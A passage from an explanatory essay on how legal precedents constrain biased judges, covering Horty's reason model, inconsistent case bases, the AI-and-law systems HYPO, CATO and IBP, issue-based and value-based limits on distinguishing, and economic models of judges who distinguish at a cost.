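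*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special kind of reason model, in which every court cites all the factors that favoured the winner. Mullins connects the result model to the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, who argued that the ratio links a case's material facts to its outcome, and who gave little importance to how the court worded its reasons. The difference between the models also depends on later courts taking short reasons at face value, because a court that may reread a short reason as a long one can regain the freedom it would have under the result model.

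### Switching sides three times

Each distinction adds a ranking that binds later decisions. Suppose one adjudicator hears every complaint against the airline, and her feelings about the passengers have nothing to do with their animals. She dislikes the man with the crocodile and decides for the airline, citing the risk. She likes the woman with the dog and decides for her, citing its status as an assistance animal. A third passenger, whom she dislikes, brings a leashed assistance dog that also presents a risk, and somebody else on the flight has a severe allergy to dogs. She decides for the airline, citing the allergy.

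All three decisions are permissible. Each cites a factor absent from the decision she wanted to avoid, so the case base stays consistent, and she has reached the outcome she wanted every time. But the decisions leave her less freedom in later cases. The three cases involve two factors for passengers (restraint and assistance status) and two for airlines (risk and allergy). Each side can have either factor or both, so there are nine possible disputes in which both sides have at least one factor. For each dispute, the table gives the outcome that her decisions now require and a case that requires it.

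| In the passenger's favour | Against: risk only | Against: allergy only | Against: risk and allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint only | Airline (crocodile case) | Airline (allergy case) | Airline (crocodile case) |
| Assistance status only | Passenger (dog case) | Airline (allergy case) | Airline (allergy case) |
| Restraint and assistance status | Passenger (dog case) | Airline (allergy case) | Airline (allergy case) |

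The crocodile case settled two of these nine disputes, the dog case settled two more, and the allergy case settled the other five. If a passenger she dislikes now arrives with an assistance dog that presents a risk, and nobody on board has an allergy, she has to decide for the passenger. If she had followed the crocodile case in both later disputes, citing the risk each time, she would have settled only six of the nine, so distinguishing twice has committed her to more than following would have.

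She could have kept more freedom by giving longer reasons. Suppose she had cited restraint and assistance status together in the dog case, and risk and allergy together in the third. The winners would have been the same and her decisions just as permissible, but they would have settled only five of the nine disputes. For example, a passenger with an unrestrained assistance dog that presents a risk would have had no precedent to rely on. An adjudicator who expects her sympathies to change has a motive to write reasons that apply to as few future cases as possible.

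She can also continue the run if she finds another factor. Suppose the airline could have seated the dog in an empty cabin, and this counts in the passenger's favour. There are now 21 possible disputes with something on both sides, and her three decisions leave ten of them open. One is the allergy case with an empty cabin added, where she can switch back to the passenger. When each case repeats all the facts of the one before, every switch uses up a factor, so the run must end if the list of factors is finite and nobody can add to it. It ends quickly if the list is short, but with dozens of factors she could follow her sympathies for a long time before her own decisions ruled that out.

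### How much one precedent controls

The room for distinguishing a single precedent depends on how many factors its reason outweighed. Suppose that *m* recognised factors can favour the side that lost, and that *k* of them were present in the precedent. The earlier court decided that its reason outweighed all *k*. Among new cases in which that reason applies, the precedent therefore binds any whose factors for that side all come from those *k*. Each factor may be present or absent, so the precedent binds 2<sup>k</sup> of the 2<sup>m</sup> possible combinations, and a later court can distinguish it in the rest.

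Jo's ruling does fairly well on this count. Two factors can favour bed, and one of them was present in Emma's case, so the ruling binds two of the four possible combinations. It covers a child of nine or more who has nothing against her or only an unfinished dinner, but no child with unfinished homework. If ten factors can favour the losing side in a legal dispute, and two of them were present in the precedent, the precedent binds 4 of 1,024 combinations, or about 0.4 percent. In each of the other 1,020, the court can find at least one factor that was not outweighed in the precedent.

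Each further factor that a court overcomes doubles the number of combinations its decision binds, while each factor added to the list halves the share of combinations it binds. It also matters whether the opposing factors appeared together. Two precedents that rest on the same reason, each decided in spite of a different pair of factors, bind seven combinations between them, while one precedent decided in spite of all four binds sixteen. The first two bind fewer because neither court held that the reason outweighs all four factors at once. The proposal to compare cases one legal issue at a time works by keeping *m* small for each comparison.

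The figure of 0.4 percent probably understates how often precedents bind, because it gives every combination of factors equal weight, as if a case with nine factors for one side were as common as a case with one or two. It would be right if each of the ten factors had an even chance of being present, independently of the others, but most factors are probably much rarer. If each were present in one case in ten, about 43 percent of the cases within the precedent's reason would have none of the eight factors that the precedent lacked, and the precedent would bind all of those cases. If each were present in one case in twenty, the figure would be about 66 percent. Factors also tend to occur together. A child who has left her dinner may well have left her homework too, so the precedents that matter most are those that dealt with the usual combinations.

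The selection of cases for litigation has the opposite effect, since people seldom litigate what a precedent plainly settles. A judge who prefers one outcome will also look harder for a new factor. The count shows how quickly the number of possible escapes grows with the list of factors, but estimating how often a real court could escape would require data on which combinations of factors occur.

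### The same limits in two forms

Horty proves in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that the reason model and the Raz/Simpson conditions permit the same decisions, even though the conditions are entirely about how courts may change a rule and the model is stated without reference to changing rules. The idea behind the proof is simple when there is one precedent.

If a court departs from the precedent by citing a reason with at least one new factor, as the reason model requires, it can add an exception to the old rule for cases where that reason applies. The exception narrows the rule but doesn't change the old outcome, because the old case lacked the new factor, so both Raz/Simpson conditions hold. If the court instead cites only factors that were present in the old case, an exception for that reason would cover the old case too, and the narrowed rule would no longer support the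 old decision. The condition on past outcomes therefore rules out the same decision that the reason model rules out as inconsistent.

The trust case works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the later court as keeping every fact in the earlier ratio and adding the recipient's reliance on the gift. In the reason model, the court reaches the same decision by citing her reliance as its reason and thereby ranking it above the earlier ratio.

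The equivalence concerns exceptions made up of reasons for the side that lost the earlier case. A court might instead narrow the old rule by adding a fact that helped the earlier winner, such as Emma's finished chores. This is called restrictive reinterpretation, and the basic reason model does not allow it.

The rule-based account leaves open why a court that believes it can improve an old rule should accept only improvements that meet the Raz/Simpson conditions. Horty's result answers this: on the reason model, the conditions preserve the comparisons that earlier courts made. Horty therefore proposes that courts are really building a shared ordering, rather than creating and modifying rules, by a procedure that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances".

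The ordering also separates distinguishing from overruling. The judge who decides for the passenger because of the assistance dog distinguishes the precedent, adding a comparison that the case base lacked. Deciding for her because of the leash would be overruling, since it would reverse a comparison already in the case base.

However, if the two accounts permit the same decisions, moving from rules to reasons cannot by itself close the loophole, because a biased court can still draw every distinction it could have drawn under the Raz/Simpson conditions. Suppose the recognised factors for passengers include having booked early. The judge could rule that the booking date outweighs the safety risk, and the decision would be permissible because no earlier court had compared them. The model requires only that her new ranking not conflict with old ones, even if nobody could believe it.

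Lamond's own account is more demanding here, at least on its face, because the judge must ask whether the early booking tips the balance. Most judges would say no, but when the new factor is as substantial as assistance status, an honest judge could answer either way. Horty's priority ordering binds courts only to comparisons that earlier courts have made, and he, too, expects them to use ordinary judgment on new ones.

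*No Reasons* (2018) argues that Lamond's account, at its core, permits the same decisions as Raz's but relies on several contestable assumptions that Raz does not need. If this is right, both accounts leave a biased court equally free, so the choice between rules and reasons has to depend on which better explains what courts are doing.

### When precedents already conflict

The basic reason model assumes that the case base starts out consistent. Real case bases are often inconsistent because courts overlook precedents, misread them or disagree. Adding a new decision cannot make an inconsistent case base consistent, so no decision then meets the model's definition of permissible.

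Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a repair that Horty had suggested. A court may leave existing conflicts in the case base, but it may not introduce new ones. This is the same test as before when the case base is consistent. Canavotto proves that even when the case base is inconsistent, the court always has at least one permissible decision and never has a duty to decide for both sides.

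Her test compares a proposed decision with two kinds of precedent. A *defeater* reached the opposite outcome for a reason that is also present in the new case, even though the reason the court now proposes to use was present too. A *supporter* reached the same outcome for a reason contained in the court's proposed reason, even though every opposing factor in the new case was present. The repaired model forbids exactly those decisions that have at least one defeater and no supporter.

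Canavotto applies this to people who have moved abroad and want to change the country where they pay income tax. Mr A had spent only one month in the new country but had a permanent job there. He lost because of the short stay. Mrs B had also spent only one month there and had a permanent job, and she had opened a local bank account as well. She won because of the job. These decisions conflict, since one ranks the short stay above the job and the other ranks the job above the short stay. (Mrs B's court could have avoided the conflict by citing the bank account.)

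Mr C then applies. He has spent one month in the new country and has a permanent job there, but he still owns a house in his home country. Any decision for him would have to rest on the job, and Mr A's case is a defeater. Mrs B's case cannot support him, because she won without a house counting against her, so he must lose. A court faced with two conflicting precedents is therefore still bound in some of the cases that resemble them.

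An inconsistent case base does free the court in some cases. Suppose Mr D has spent one month abroad and has a permanent job there, with no other factor on either side. A decision against him has Mr A's case as a supporter and Mrs B's as a defeater, and a decision for him has the reverse. Both decisions are permissible, so a court can reach the one it prefers by citing the precedent that supports it, without distinguishing either case. Under a consistent case base, a court that wanted to avoid a precedent covering Mr D would have to find a new factor.

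Canavotto suggests a way to choose between permissible decisions that each contradict some precedent. One is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In one of her examples, every possible decision for the plaintiff has one defeater and at least one supporter, while the only possible decision for the defendant has two defeaters and one supporter, so the plaintiff should win. This rule would restrain a biased court when the precedents favour one side, but it doesn't settle Mr D's case, which is a tie. It is also weaker if the same biased decision-maker produced many of the precedents, because each past decision for the favoured side may count as another supporter.

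The test is at least practical for someone checking whether a decision introduced a new conflict. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, but Canavotto's method needs at most 150 comparisons if there are fifty past cases for each side.

Some conflicts also disappear once the model records which court decided each case, and when. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) represents court hierarchy, overruling and decisions made *per incuriam* (in ignorance of binding law). On its account, a court can discard a decision that ignored a higher court's binding precedent, but a lower court bound by that decision must still follow it. If Mrs B's court had been bound by Mr A's case and had overlooked it, a court with the power to discard her case would have no conflict to exploit, and Mr D would lose. If the two decisions have equal standing, the court can still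 choose which one to follow.

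## Limiting distinctions to differences that matter

Under the reason model, a judge who likes a passenger may rule that his early booking outweighs the safety risk from his animal, as long as no earlier court has compared the two. The airline would object that the booking date has nothing to do with safety. Well before Horty published his model, computer scientists had built systems that could generate such objections. In these systems, a difference between two cases helps someone escape a precedent only if it weakens the argument from that precedent.

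### Differences that an advocate can use

The approach began with HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO'S legacy*, calls it the most influential project in AI and law. HYPO dealt with US trade-secrets law, which protects a company's valuable information against misappropriation if the company has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. It constructed an argument in which one side cites a precedent, the other side distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, and the first side replies, but it did not decide the dispute. It could argue for either party, much like an advocate who starts from the outcome she wants. Its rules for distinguishing therefore indicate which differences even an openly partisan reasoner may cite.

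HYPO compared cases by thirteen legally relevant aspects, which its designers called dimensions, and ignored surface facts. Typically only four or five dimensions applied to a given case. Bench-Capon explains the need to look past surface facts with a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking it. A lawyer in the car case could not have distinguished the urn precedent by pointing out that an urn has no wheels.

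A difference also had to help the side that cited it. When a plaintiff relies on a case that an earlier plaintiff won, the defendant can cite a strength that only the earlier plaintiff had, or a weakness that only the new one has. In a dispute over the manufacture of blind rivets, for example, the plaintiff, USM, could cite *Space Aero v. Darling*, and the defendant could answer that USM had disclosed secrets to outsiders, while the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not. The same two kinds of difference count under the result model.

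HYPO also allowed distinctions of degree. If the defendant in *Space Aero* had gained a larger competitive advantage from the information than USM's rival did, the rival could cite that difference. Two cases rarely match exactly in degree, so a biased reasoner would nearly always have something to cite. But the plaintiff could argue that the weakness was not fatal if she found a case in which a plaintiff at least as weak in that respect had still won.

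### Emphasising and downplaying

Ashley and Vincent Aleven later developed CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO describes cases using 26 factors, 13 for each side, and so leaves out most differences of degree. It also arranges the factors in a hierarchy. Each factor at the bottom supports one or more broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. These concerns support the issues a court has to settle, such as whether the information was a trade secret. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) describes the hierarchy as capturing how much a similarity or difference matters, given the purposes of the law.

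Someone who distinguishes a precedent in CATO can emphasise the difference by showing that it leaves a concern without support. The opponent can downplay the difference by pointing to another fact that supports the same concern. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* illustrates this with two invented cases. The table compares the precedent, which the plaintiff won, with the new case.

| Fact | Side it favours | Precedent | New case |
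|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| The defendant used deception | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| The defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| The plaintiff disclosed secrets to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| The information was available elsewhere | Defendant | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the judge wants the defendant to win. She has two possible distinctions, because the new plaintiff lacks two strengths that the earlier one had. The absence of deception is a weak distinction. Deception mattered in the precedent because it showed that the defendant had used improper means, and the bribe shows the same thing. The plaintiff can therefore downplay the difference by substituting bribery for deception.

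She cannot do the same for the missing security measures. In the earlier case, such measures showed that the plaintiff had tried to keep the information secret, and nothing else in the new case shows such an effort. The defendant can emphasise this difference, and he wins in the example.

The hierarchy also restrains a judge who favours the plaintiff. She might want to argue that the bribe makes up for the missing security measures, since bribery and security measures both favour the plaintiff. But the bribe concerns how the defendant got the information, not whether the plaintiff protected it. In CATO, one factor can replace or cancel another only if some concern or issue in the hierarchy lies above both, and the reply is more persuasive the closer that common point is. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* criticises a later method for ignoring this and so generating implausible arguments,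 such as that a bribe cancels the ease of reverse-engineering a product. CATO's restriction works only because its hierarchy stops at the issues. If it continued up to the outcome of the case, all the plaintiff's factors would share that outcome, and any of them could replace any other.

An opponent can also downplay a new weakness by cancelling it. In an example from *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022), a plaintiff relies on *Bryce*, where security measures were enough to show that an earlier plaintiff had maintained secrecy. The defendant points out that the new plaintiff, unlike the earlier one, disclosed the information to outsiders. The plaintiff replies that she restricted those disclosures. Bench-Capon and Atkinson add that the court must still decide whether the restrictions are strong enough to cancel the disclosures, and a judge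 who favours the defendant can easily decide that they are not. In a few cases the answer is obvious. For example, a plaintiff who has waived confidentiality cannot cancel the waiver by citing a nondisclosure agreement.

### Significant distinctions

HYPO and CATO gave arguments to both sides and left the user to judge between them. A user who wanted a particular outcome could therefore accept the distinction and ignore the reply. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turn the two moves into definitions that a program can apply, which also lets them test language models on the task. For a precedent that the plaintiff won, and a factor in her favour that the new case lacks, the definitions come to this:

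- *Effective support.* A factor effectively supports a concern if every link between them is strong. If any link is weak, the support counts only when no factor for the other side has a strong path to the same concern.
- *Downplaying.* The plaintiff can downplay the missing factor if some other factor in her favour effectively supports one of the concerns above it.
- *Emphasising.* The defendant can emphasise the missing factor if, for at least one of those concerns, the plaintiff has no such support.
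- *Significance.* The distinction is significant if the defendant can emphasise it and the plaintiff cannot downplay it.

In the invented cases, the missing security measures are a significant distinction, but the missing deception is not. The condition on weak links stops a plaintiff from using weak evidence to make up for a missing fact. If a product's uniqueness is only weak evidence that competitors do not know how it works, and the defendant has strong evidence that they do, the plaintiff cannot use that uniqueness to downplay a distinction on that point.

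Once the factors and the hierarchy are fixed, whether a distinction is significant no longer depends on what the person applying the definitions wants. This removes some of the most useful options for motivated reasoning. A judge may sincerely feel that deception is much worse than bribery because she wants the defendant to win, but her feeling does not affect the result. Where a significant distinction exists, she can still distinguish the case when she likes the defendant and follow the precedent when she does not, because the definitions identify a gap in the argument from the precedent but do not determine whether it should change the outcome.

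The definition of significance can also lead a judge to dismiss a difference too quickly. Suppose that an earlier plaintiff had a non-disclosure agreement, which showed both that she protected her secret and that the defendant owed her confidentiality. A new plaintiff has no agreement, but she did take security measures. These are evidence that she protected her secret, so she can downplay the missing agreement, and the distinction is not significant. But nothing in her case shows a confidential relationship, and without one she may have no claim. A judge who favours her could use the definition to ignore a difference that ought to matter, by letting her evidence of secrecy make up for the missing evidence of confidentiality.

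### One issue at a time

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, propose that courts apply precedents to separate issues instead of whole cases. They start from a problem with the reason model. Suppose plaintiffs have won two cases. In one, security measures outweighed competitors' ability to reverse-engineer the product. In the other, restrictions on disclosures to outsiders outweighed the disclosures themselves. A new plaintiff has both strengths and both weaknesses. She should apparently win, since each weakness has already been outweighed by one of her strengths.

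The reason model nevertheless leaves the court free to decide either way. A judge who favours the defendant can base her decision on the two weaknesses together, because no earlier court has weighed them together. She can distinguish the reverse engineering case by pointing to the disclosures, and the disclosure case by pointing to the possibility of reverse engineering. She can therefore avoid both precedents even though earlier courts have already dealt with each weakness separately.

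The issue-based proposal starts with a tree of legal issues. In a trade-secrets case, for example, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable and the plaintiff kept it secret. The defendant misappropriated it if he obtained it by improper means or used it in breach of a confidential relationship. Courts weigh factors only within each issue, then combine the answers by ordinary logic. They therefore cannot use a fact that bears on one issue to distinguish a ruling on another.

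Bench-Capon and Atkinson apply this to *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Others could easily have duplicated the recipe, and Mason had disclosed it in negotiations. But the product was unique, and the distillery knew that the recipe was confidential. In an earlier case, *K and G*, the uniqueness of a product had outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering. In *National Instruments*, the defendant's knowledge that information was confidential had outweighed its disclosure in negotiations.

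A judge who compares whole cases can distinguish both precedents, because *K and G* involved no disclosure in negotiations and the court in *National Instruments* did not count the possibility of reverse engineering in the defendant's favour. If she takes one issue at a time, *K and G* settles that the recipe was valuable and *National Instruments* settles that the relationship was confidential, so she must find for Mason on both issues. Bench-Capon and Atkinson go through six cases in an order chosen for illustration. In three of them, the earlier cases seem to make the outcome clear, but the ordinary reason model binds the court in only one of the three, while the issue-based version binds it in all of them.

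They also argue that courts already work this way. When the court in *Mason* discussed secrecy, it cited three earlier decisions without considering the parts of them unrelated to secrecy. IBP, a program that adapted CATO to predict outcomes by issue, reached a prediction in 99.5 percent of cases, compared with 73.1 percent for a system that considered cases as wholes. This is good evidence that a reasoner can get an answer from precedents more often by dividing them into issues, but it does not show that a judge who dislikes the answer would accept it.

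The proposal also reduces the number of precedents needed to settle a question. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million (2<sup>26</sup>) descriptions of a whole case. In the more detailed tree in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, no node has more than five considerations directly below it, so at most 32 (2<sup>5</sup>) precedents would settle any node. Many nodes need fewer. For example, whether a plaintiff took adequate measures with outsiders depends on whether she disclosed the information to them and whether she restricted the disclosures. Only three combinations can occur, because she can't restrict disclosures she never made.

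Some precedents also help to settle several nodes, so fewer than 150 precedents would be enough for the whole tree. That estimate holds even under the result model, and applying the reason model to each issue would lower it. IBP used more than 180 cases, so a collection of this size is realistic. But the precedents would have to cover the right combinations, and the paper warns that any collection probably includes some biased or mistaken decisions.

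Under the proposal, a judge who favours the passenger with the early booking could not distinguish the precedent just by pointing to the booking date. If the issue is whether the animal is safe to carry, that date is irrelevant. The judge would have to find an issue to which the date is relevant, such as whether the airline had enough time to make arrangements, and show that this issue affects the outcome.

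That suggests a biased judge might respond by arguing about which issue a fact belongs to. Catalogues of factors separate some facts that are easy to confuse. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which still uses CATO's factors, distinguishes information that somebody could reverse-engineer from information that the defendant actually reverse-engineered. Bench-Capon and Atkinson assign the first to the issue of whether the information was valuable. The second bears on whether the defendant used the information and whether he used improper means. A judge who treats information that could be reverse-engineered as if the defendant had reverse-engineered it moves the fact to a different issue, where different precedents apply.

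The position of one factor in the tree can reverse a result. In the example with two strengths and two weaknesses, if security measures bear only on secrecy, nothing opposes the argument that information is worthless when competitors can reverse-engineer it, and the plaintiff loses. If security measures also bear on value, both precedents apply and she wins. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* puts security measures under both issues because this fits the reasoning in *Mason*. Past outcomes therefore limit how a judge may draw the tree, at least where a different tree would make a decided case come out wrong.

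Broad issues leave a judge more discretion than narrow ones. If a court asks only whether the information was a trade secret, it can weigh everything about value and secrecy together, and few precedents will match. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that finer issues constrain more decisions. But they prevent trade-offs that an impartial judge might want to make, such as letting the high value of information make up for modest efforts to protect it.

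A judge may also deny that a fact amounts to a factor. In *Emery v. Marcan*, a court held that showing parts drawings to a limited number of outsiders did not necessarily destroy their secrecy. A judge who wants a plaintiff to win could say that her disclosures were also too few to count, leaving nothing to weigh against her precautions. Bench-Capon and Atkinson think precedents should constrain this step separately, by fixing how much disclosure is enough to count.

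### Whether the middle of the hierarchy binds

The issue-based approach uses the factors and the issues but leaves out the concerns between them, called intermediate factors. Canavotto and Horty argue in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* that rulings about these should also bind later decision-makers.

In one example, Emma asks Jo for ice cream. Emma folded her clothes and turned in her homework, but she threw her toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Jo reasons that because Emma folded her clothes, she tidied her room and so behaved at home. Jo accepts that Emma misbehaved at school by being inattentive, but decides that her behaviour at home matters more. Max then asks Jack for ice cream. Max made his bed but interrupted his teacher.

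If Jo's decision ranks only the particular facts, Jack can refuse, because it ranks folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive, and Max did none of these things. But Jo's reasoning also ranked good behaviour at home above misbehaviour at school, and Max's request raises the same conflict. Canavotto and Horty think Jack must therefore say yes. On their view, he cannot escape Jo's ruling just because Max behaved well and badly in new ways, whereas a reasoner bound only by particular facts could escape it whenever the facts change.

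In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon argues that intermediate factors are invaluable for explaining decisions but should not constrain outcomes. His main reason, which Canavotto and Horty quote, is that judges might not acknowledge intermediate factors, because these come from researchers' analysis of past decisions. Judges have to address issues, however, because those usually come from legislation, leading cases or authoritative commentaries. Canavotto and Horty do not dispute this for trade-secrets law, but they reply that people often agree about the middle of a hierarchy, as families do when they treat making a bed as part of tidying a room. They add that particular factors also depend on agreement, because a ranking of factors means little to a court that does not recognise them.

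Reasons in the same general category can also differ in strength. Interrupting a teacher disrupts the whole class, while inattention mostly harms the child who isn't listening. Jack might reasonably accept that good behaviour at home outweighs inattention but deny that it outweighs an interruption. If Jo's ruling binds him through the general category, he cannot act on this difference, even if he has no wish to deprive Max of ice cream.

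If Jack may act on it, he can split the category into misbehaviour and serious misbehaviour, and say that Jo's ruling covered only the milder kind. That could be an honest refinement or an excuse. Intermediate factors therefore close the loophole only to the extent that people are not allowed to redraw them after seeing the next case. Leaving these factors out protects Jack's honest judgment about interruptions, but also lets him refuse Max merely because Jo has not ruled on this exact combination.

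Sometimes intermediate factors make a precedent less binding instead. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes, turned in her homework and been inattentive. Jo decided that the homework meant Emma had behaved at school despite her inattention, then gave her ice cream for behaving at home. Max has folded his clothes and been inattentive, but has not turned in his homework. If we read Jo's decision as resting only on the folded clothes, it ranks folding clothes above inattention and binds Jack to say yes to Max. Under Jo's full reasoning, Jack may refuse, because the homework stopped Emma's inattention from counting against her and Max has nothing comparable.

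Canavotto and Horty call the homework an enabler, a fact that lets a reason have its effect without being a reason itself. Bench-Capon would include it in Jo's reason along with the folded clothes. Either treatment would leave Jack free to distinguish Jo's decision, which seems right here because the missing homework removes a step on which her decision depended. A model that forbade this distinction would restrain biased parents, but it would also exclude a difference that matters.

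### Differences that serve a purpose

A hierarchy records that one fact can replace another but doesn't explain why. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner suggested in the 1990s that the purposes of the law provide the explanation. In a 2002 paper, they criticise models that compare only the facts and legal issues of two cases, and call for models that also consider this wider context. Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor formalised the idea in 2003. In their approach, a reasoner explains past decisions by building a theory in which deciding on a given factor promotes some value, and the ranking of values determines the ranking of factors.

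Researchers often illustrate this with old disputes about wild animals. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, a man who caught ducks for a living on his own pond won against a neighbour who frightened them away. In *Pierson v. Post*, a man hunting a fox for sport on open land lost to someone who stepped in and killed it. Neither hunter had caught his animal. A judge who wanted to distinguish the duck case could not rely on the difference between ducks and foxes, because no purpose of the law depends on it. She could say that the duck hunter was earning his living, since protecting him encourages productive work and protecting a sportsman does not.

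We can also use the same value to tell when this distinction fails. In *Young v. Hitchens*, a fisherman had almost closed his net around a shoal of pilchards when a rival got in and took them. The fisherman was working for a living, like the duck hunter, but so was his rival. Encouraging productive work therefore gave the court no reason to prefer him, and he lost.

A purpose test would rule out exceptions for children named Max, and for a better reason than that names aren't on the list of factors. It is much less effective against plausible exceptions. Jack can cite the value of education if he refuses to let Max stay up because Max has homework, or Max's health if the reason is a football match in the morning. Almost any difference that a sensible person would offer as a reason serves some purpose, so a judge who has such a difference in mind will seldom fail the test.

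She then has to say which purpose matters more. If no precedent settles the question, she can choose from many arguments. Bench-Capon and Atkinson list appeals to established social values, warnings that a ruling would encourage a flood of litigation, analogies with other areas of law, and the claim that only the legislature should decide. A judge who prefers the duck hunter can sincerely stress productive work, and one who prefers his neighbour can sincerely warn that protecting people who have not caught anything will lead to endless disputes.

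Her choice could still restrain her if it became a binding precedent. A judge who ranks productive work above avoiding litigation in a dispute about ducks would have to respect that ranking in a dispute about fish, or perhaps about trade secrets. It is unclear how widely the ranking should apply. Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that Matthias Grabmair improved on IBP with a prediction program that used values, but they leave open whether a preference between values applies throughout the law or only within one issue. They also note that factors may promote the same value to different extents. When they wrote in 2021, nobody had given a formal account of how rankings of values constrain later courts. If a ranking applies only within one issue, the judge can put productive work first to favour the duck hunter, then put avoiding litigation first to favour the next defendant she likes in a dispute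 that raises a different issue.

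## Allowing biased distinctions but making them costly

Even strict limits on which differences count leave a biased judge some freedom. *Does Political Bias in the Judiciary Matter?* (Posner 2008) asks what studies of judges' bias imply for legal reform. One possible answer is to let biased judges distinguish precedents, as long as this takes effort, they have to justify it in public, and other people can correct them. The law might then improve even if many judges want particular outcomes.

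### Two biased judges and a dog

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, model appeal judges who have policy preferences and can distinguish precedents at some personal cost. Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, restate the model in a form simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a court must decide when the owner of an unleashed dog has to compensate someone it bites. The dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place each get a score from 0 to 1, and every combination of scores is equally common. A leash is worth the trouble when the two scores add up to at least 1, so an ideal rule would make owners pay in exactly those cases.

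The first court hears evidence only about aggressiveness, so it can only choose a score above which owners pay. An impartial judge, who minds both kinds of error equally, would choose 0.5, and her rule would be wrong in 25 percent of cases. Suppose instead that the judge favours victims, and thinks it three times as bad to let off an owner who should have used a leash as to make one pay who didn't need to use one. She would choose 0.25, and her rule would be wrong in about 31 percent of cases. Nine-tenths of those errors would wrongly make owners pay.

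In a later case, a judge who favours owners just as strongly hears evidence about crowdedness. In the model, she must keep the line at 0.25 but may add a crowdedness test on each side of it. Given her preferences, her best choice is to make owners of dogs above the line pay only where crowdedness is at least 0.56, and owners of calmer dogs only where it is at least 0.94. Together, the two biased judges have produced a rule that is wrong in about 20 percent of cases, a lower error rate than an impartial judge could have achieved from evidence of aggressiveness alone.

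The second judge's bias still does harm. If a dog with a score of 0.6 bites someone in a place with a score of 0.5, the owner should pay, but he would have to only under the first rule, not the second. Nine-tenths of the remaining errors now hurt victims. An impartial judge with the same evidence would have reduced the error rate to about 16 percent.

The judges' disagreement matters because distinguishing is costly. In the table, each judge's dissatisfaction with a rule is the sum of its two error rates, weighted by how much she minds each. The weights are three-quarters and one-quarter for the biased judges, and one-half each for the impartial one.

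| Second judge | Dissatisfaction with the first rule | After drawing her own distinction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours victims | 0.094 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| Impartial | 0.156 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Favours owners | 0.219 | 0.059 | 0.160 |

If distinguishing a precedent takes effort equivalent to 0.05 on this scale, a judge who shares the first judge's bias will leave the rule as it is. The judge who dislikes the rule most has the most reason to make the effort to refine it. Gennaioli and Shleifer therefore find that judges with policy preferences distort the law, but that their disagreements also make it develop. On average, the law becomes more precise as judges bring in new facts.

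This result depends on generous assumptions. The judges in the model are biased only in how they weigh the two kinds of error, and none wants a rule she knows is worse for everyone. The model also treats mistakes in applying a rule to the facts as random. Motivated reasoning would skew those mistakes in one direction, since a judge who favours owners may sincerely see a dangerous dog as playful. The result also requires the new fact to be relevant to whether a leash was worthwhile.

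### When the new fact is irrelevant

Fernandez and Ponzetto examine what happens without that last assumption. Courts have a lot of discretion over which facts to treat as relevant, and some of the distinctions they draw are hard to justify. American courts, for example, extended manufacturers' strict liability to consumers partly through separate exceptions for soap, hair dye, dog food and fish food.

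Suppose the judge who favours owners has no evidence about crowdedness but may distinguish the first rule by the colour of the dog's coat. Colour is unrelated to whether a leash was worthwhile, so she cannot use it to correct particular errors. But she can abolish liability by requiring a colour that no dog has. This reduces her dissatisfaction from 0.219 to 0.125, so she will do it even at a cost of 0.05, although the rule is then wrong in half of all cases.

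Later judges cannot undo the harm if they must respect every distinction already drawn. Fernandez and Ponzetto prove that when distinguishing is easy enough and judges are polarised enough, the law is certain to end up with either a rule that owners always pay or a rule that they never do, even if every judge prefers something in between.

They regard this as a reason to reject such a rigid picture of precedent, because real case law seldom becomes so extreme. It also shows that a fixed cost cannot replace limits on which differences count, because the same judge, facing the same cost, makes the law more accurate with one distinction and much less accurate with the other.

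### A cost that grows with the change

In Fernandez and Ponzetto's own model, judges can make any change to a rule, but larger changes cost more. Judges have to write opinions that present their decisions as continuous with earlier law, and this takes more effort the more cases the new rule would decide differently. Each judge therefore moves the rule only part of the way towards the one she wants. While aggressiveness is the only evidence, their assumptions give a simple formula for the new cut-off:

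new cut-off = (judge's preferred cut-off + *c* × old cut-off) / (1 + *c*)

Here *c* measures how costly it is to justify a change. Suppose *c* is 3 and the old cut-off is 0.5. A judge who favours owners and prefers 0.75 moves the cut-off to about 0.56. If the next judge favours victims and prefers 0.25, she moves it back to about 0.48. If the two kinds of judge are equally common, the cut-off keeps moving around 0.5, but its variance is one-seventh that of the judges' preferred cut-offs. A higher cost reduces the variance further.

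The long-run average cut-off is the judges' average preference. In this example that is also the best cut-off, but only because Fernandez and Ponzetto assume that the judges' biases balance. If most judges favour owners, the law will settle in the owners' favour, and a higher cost of distinguishing will only delay this.

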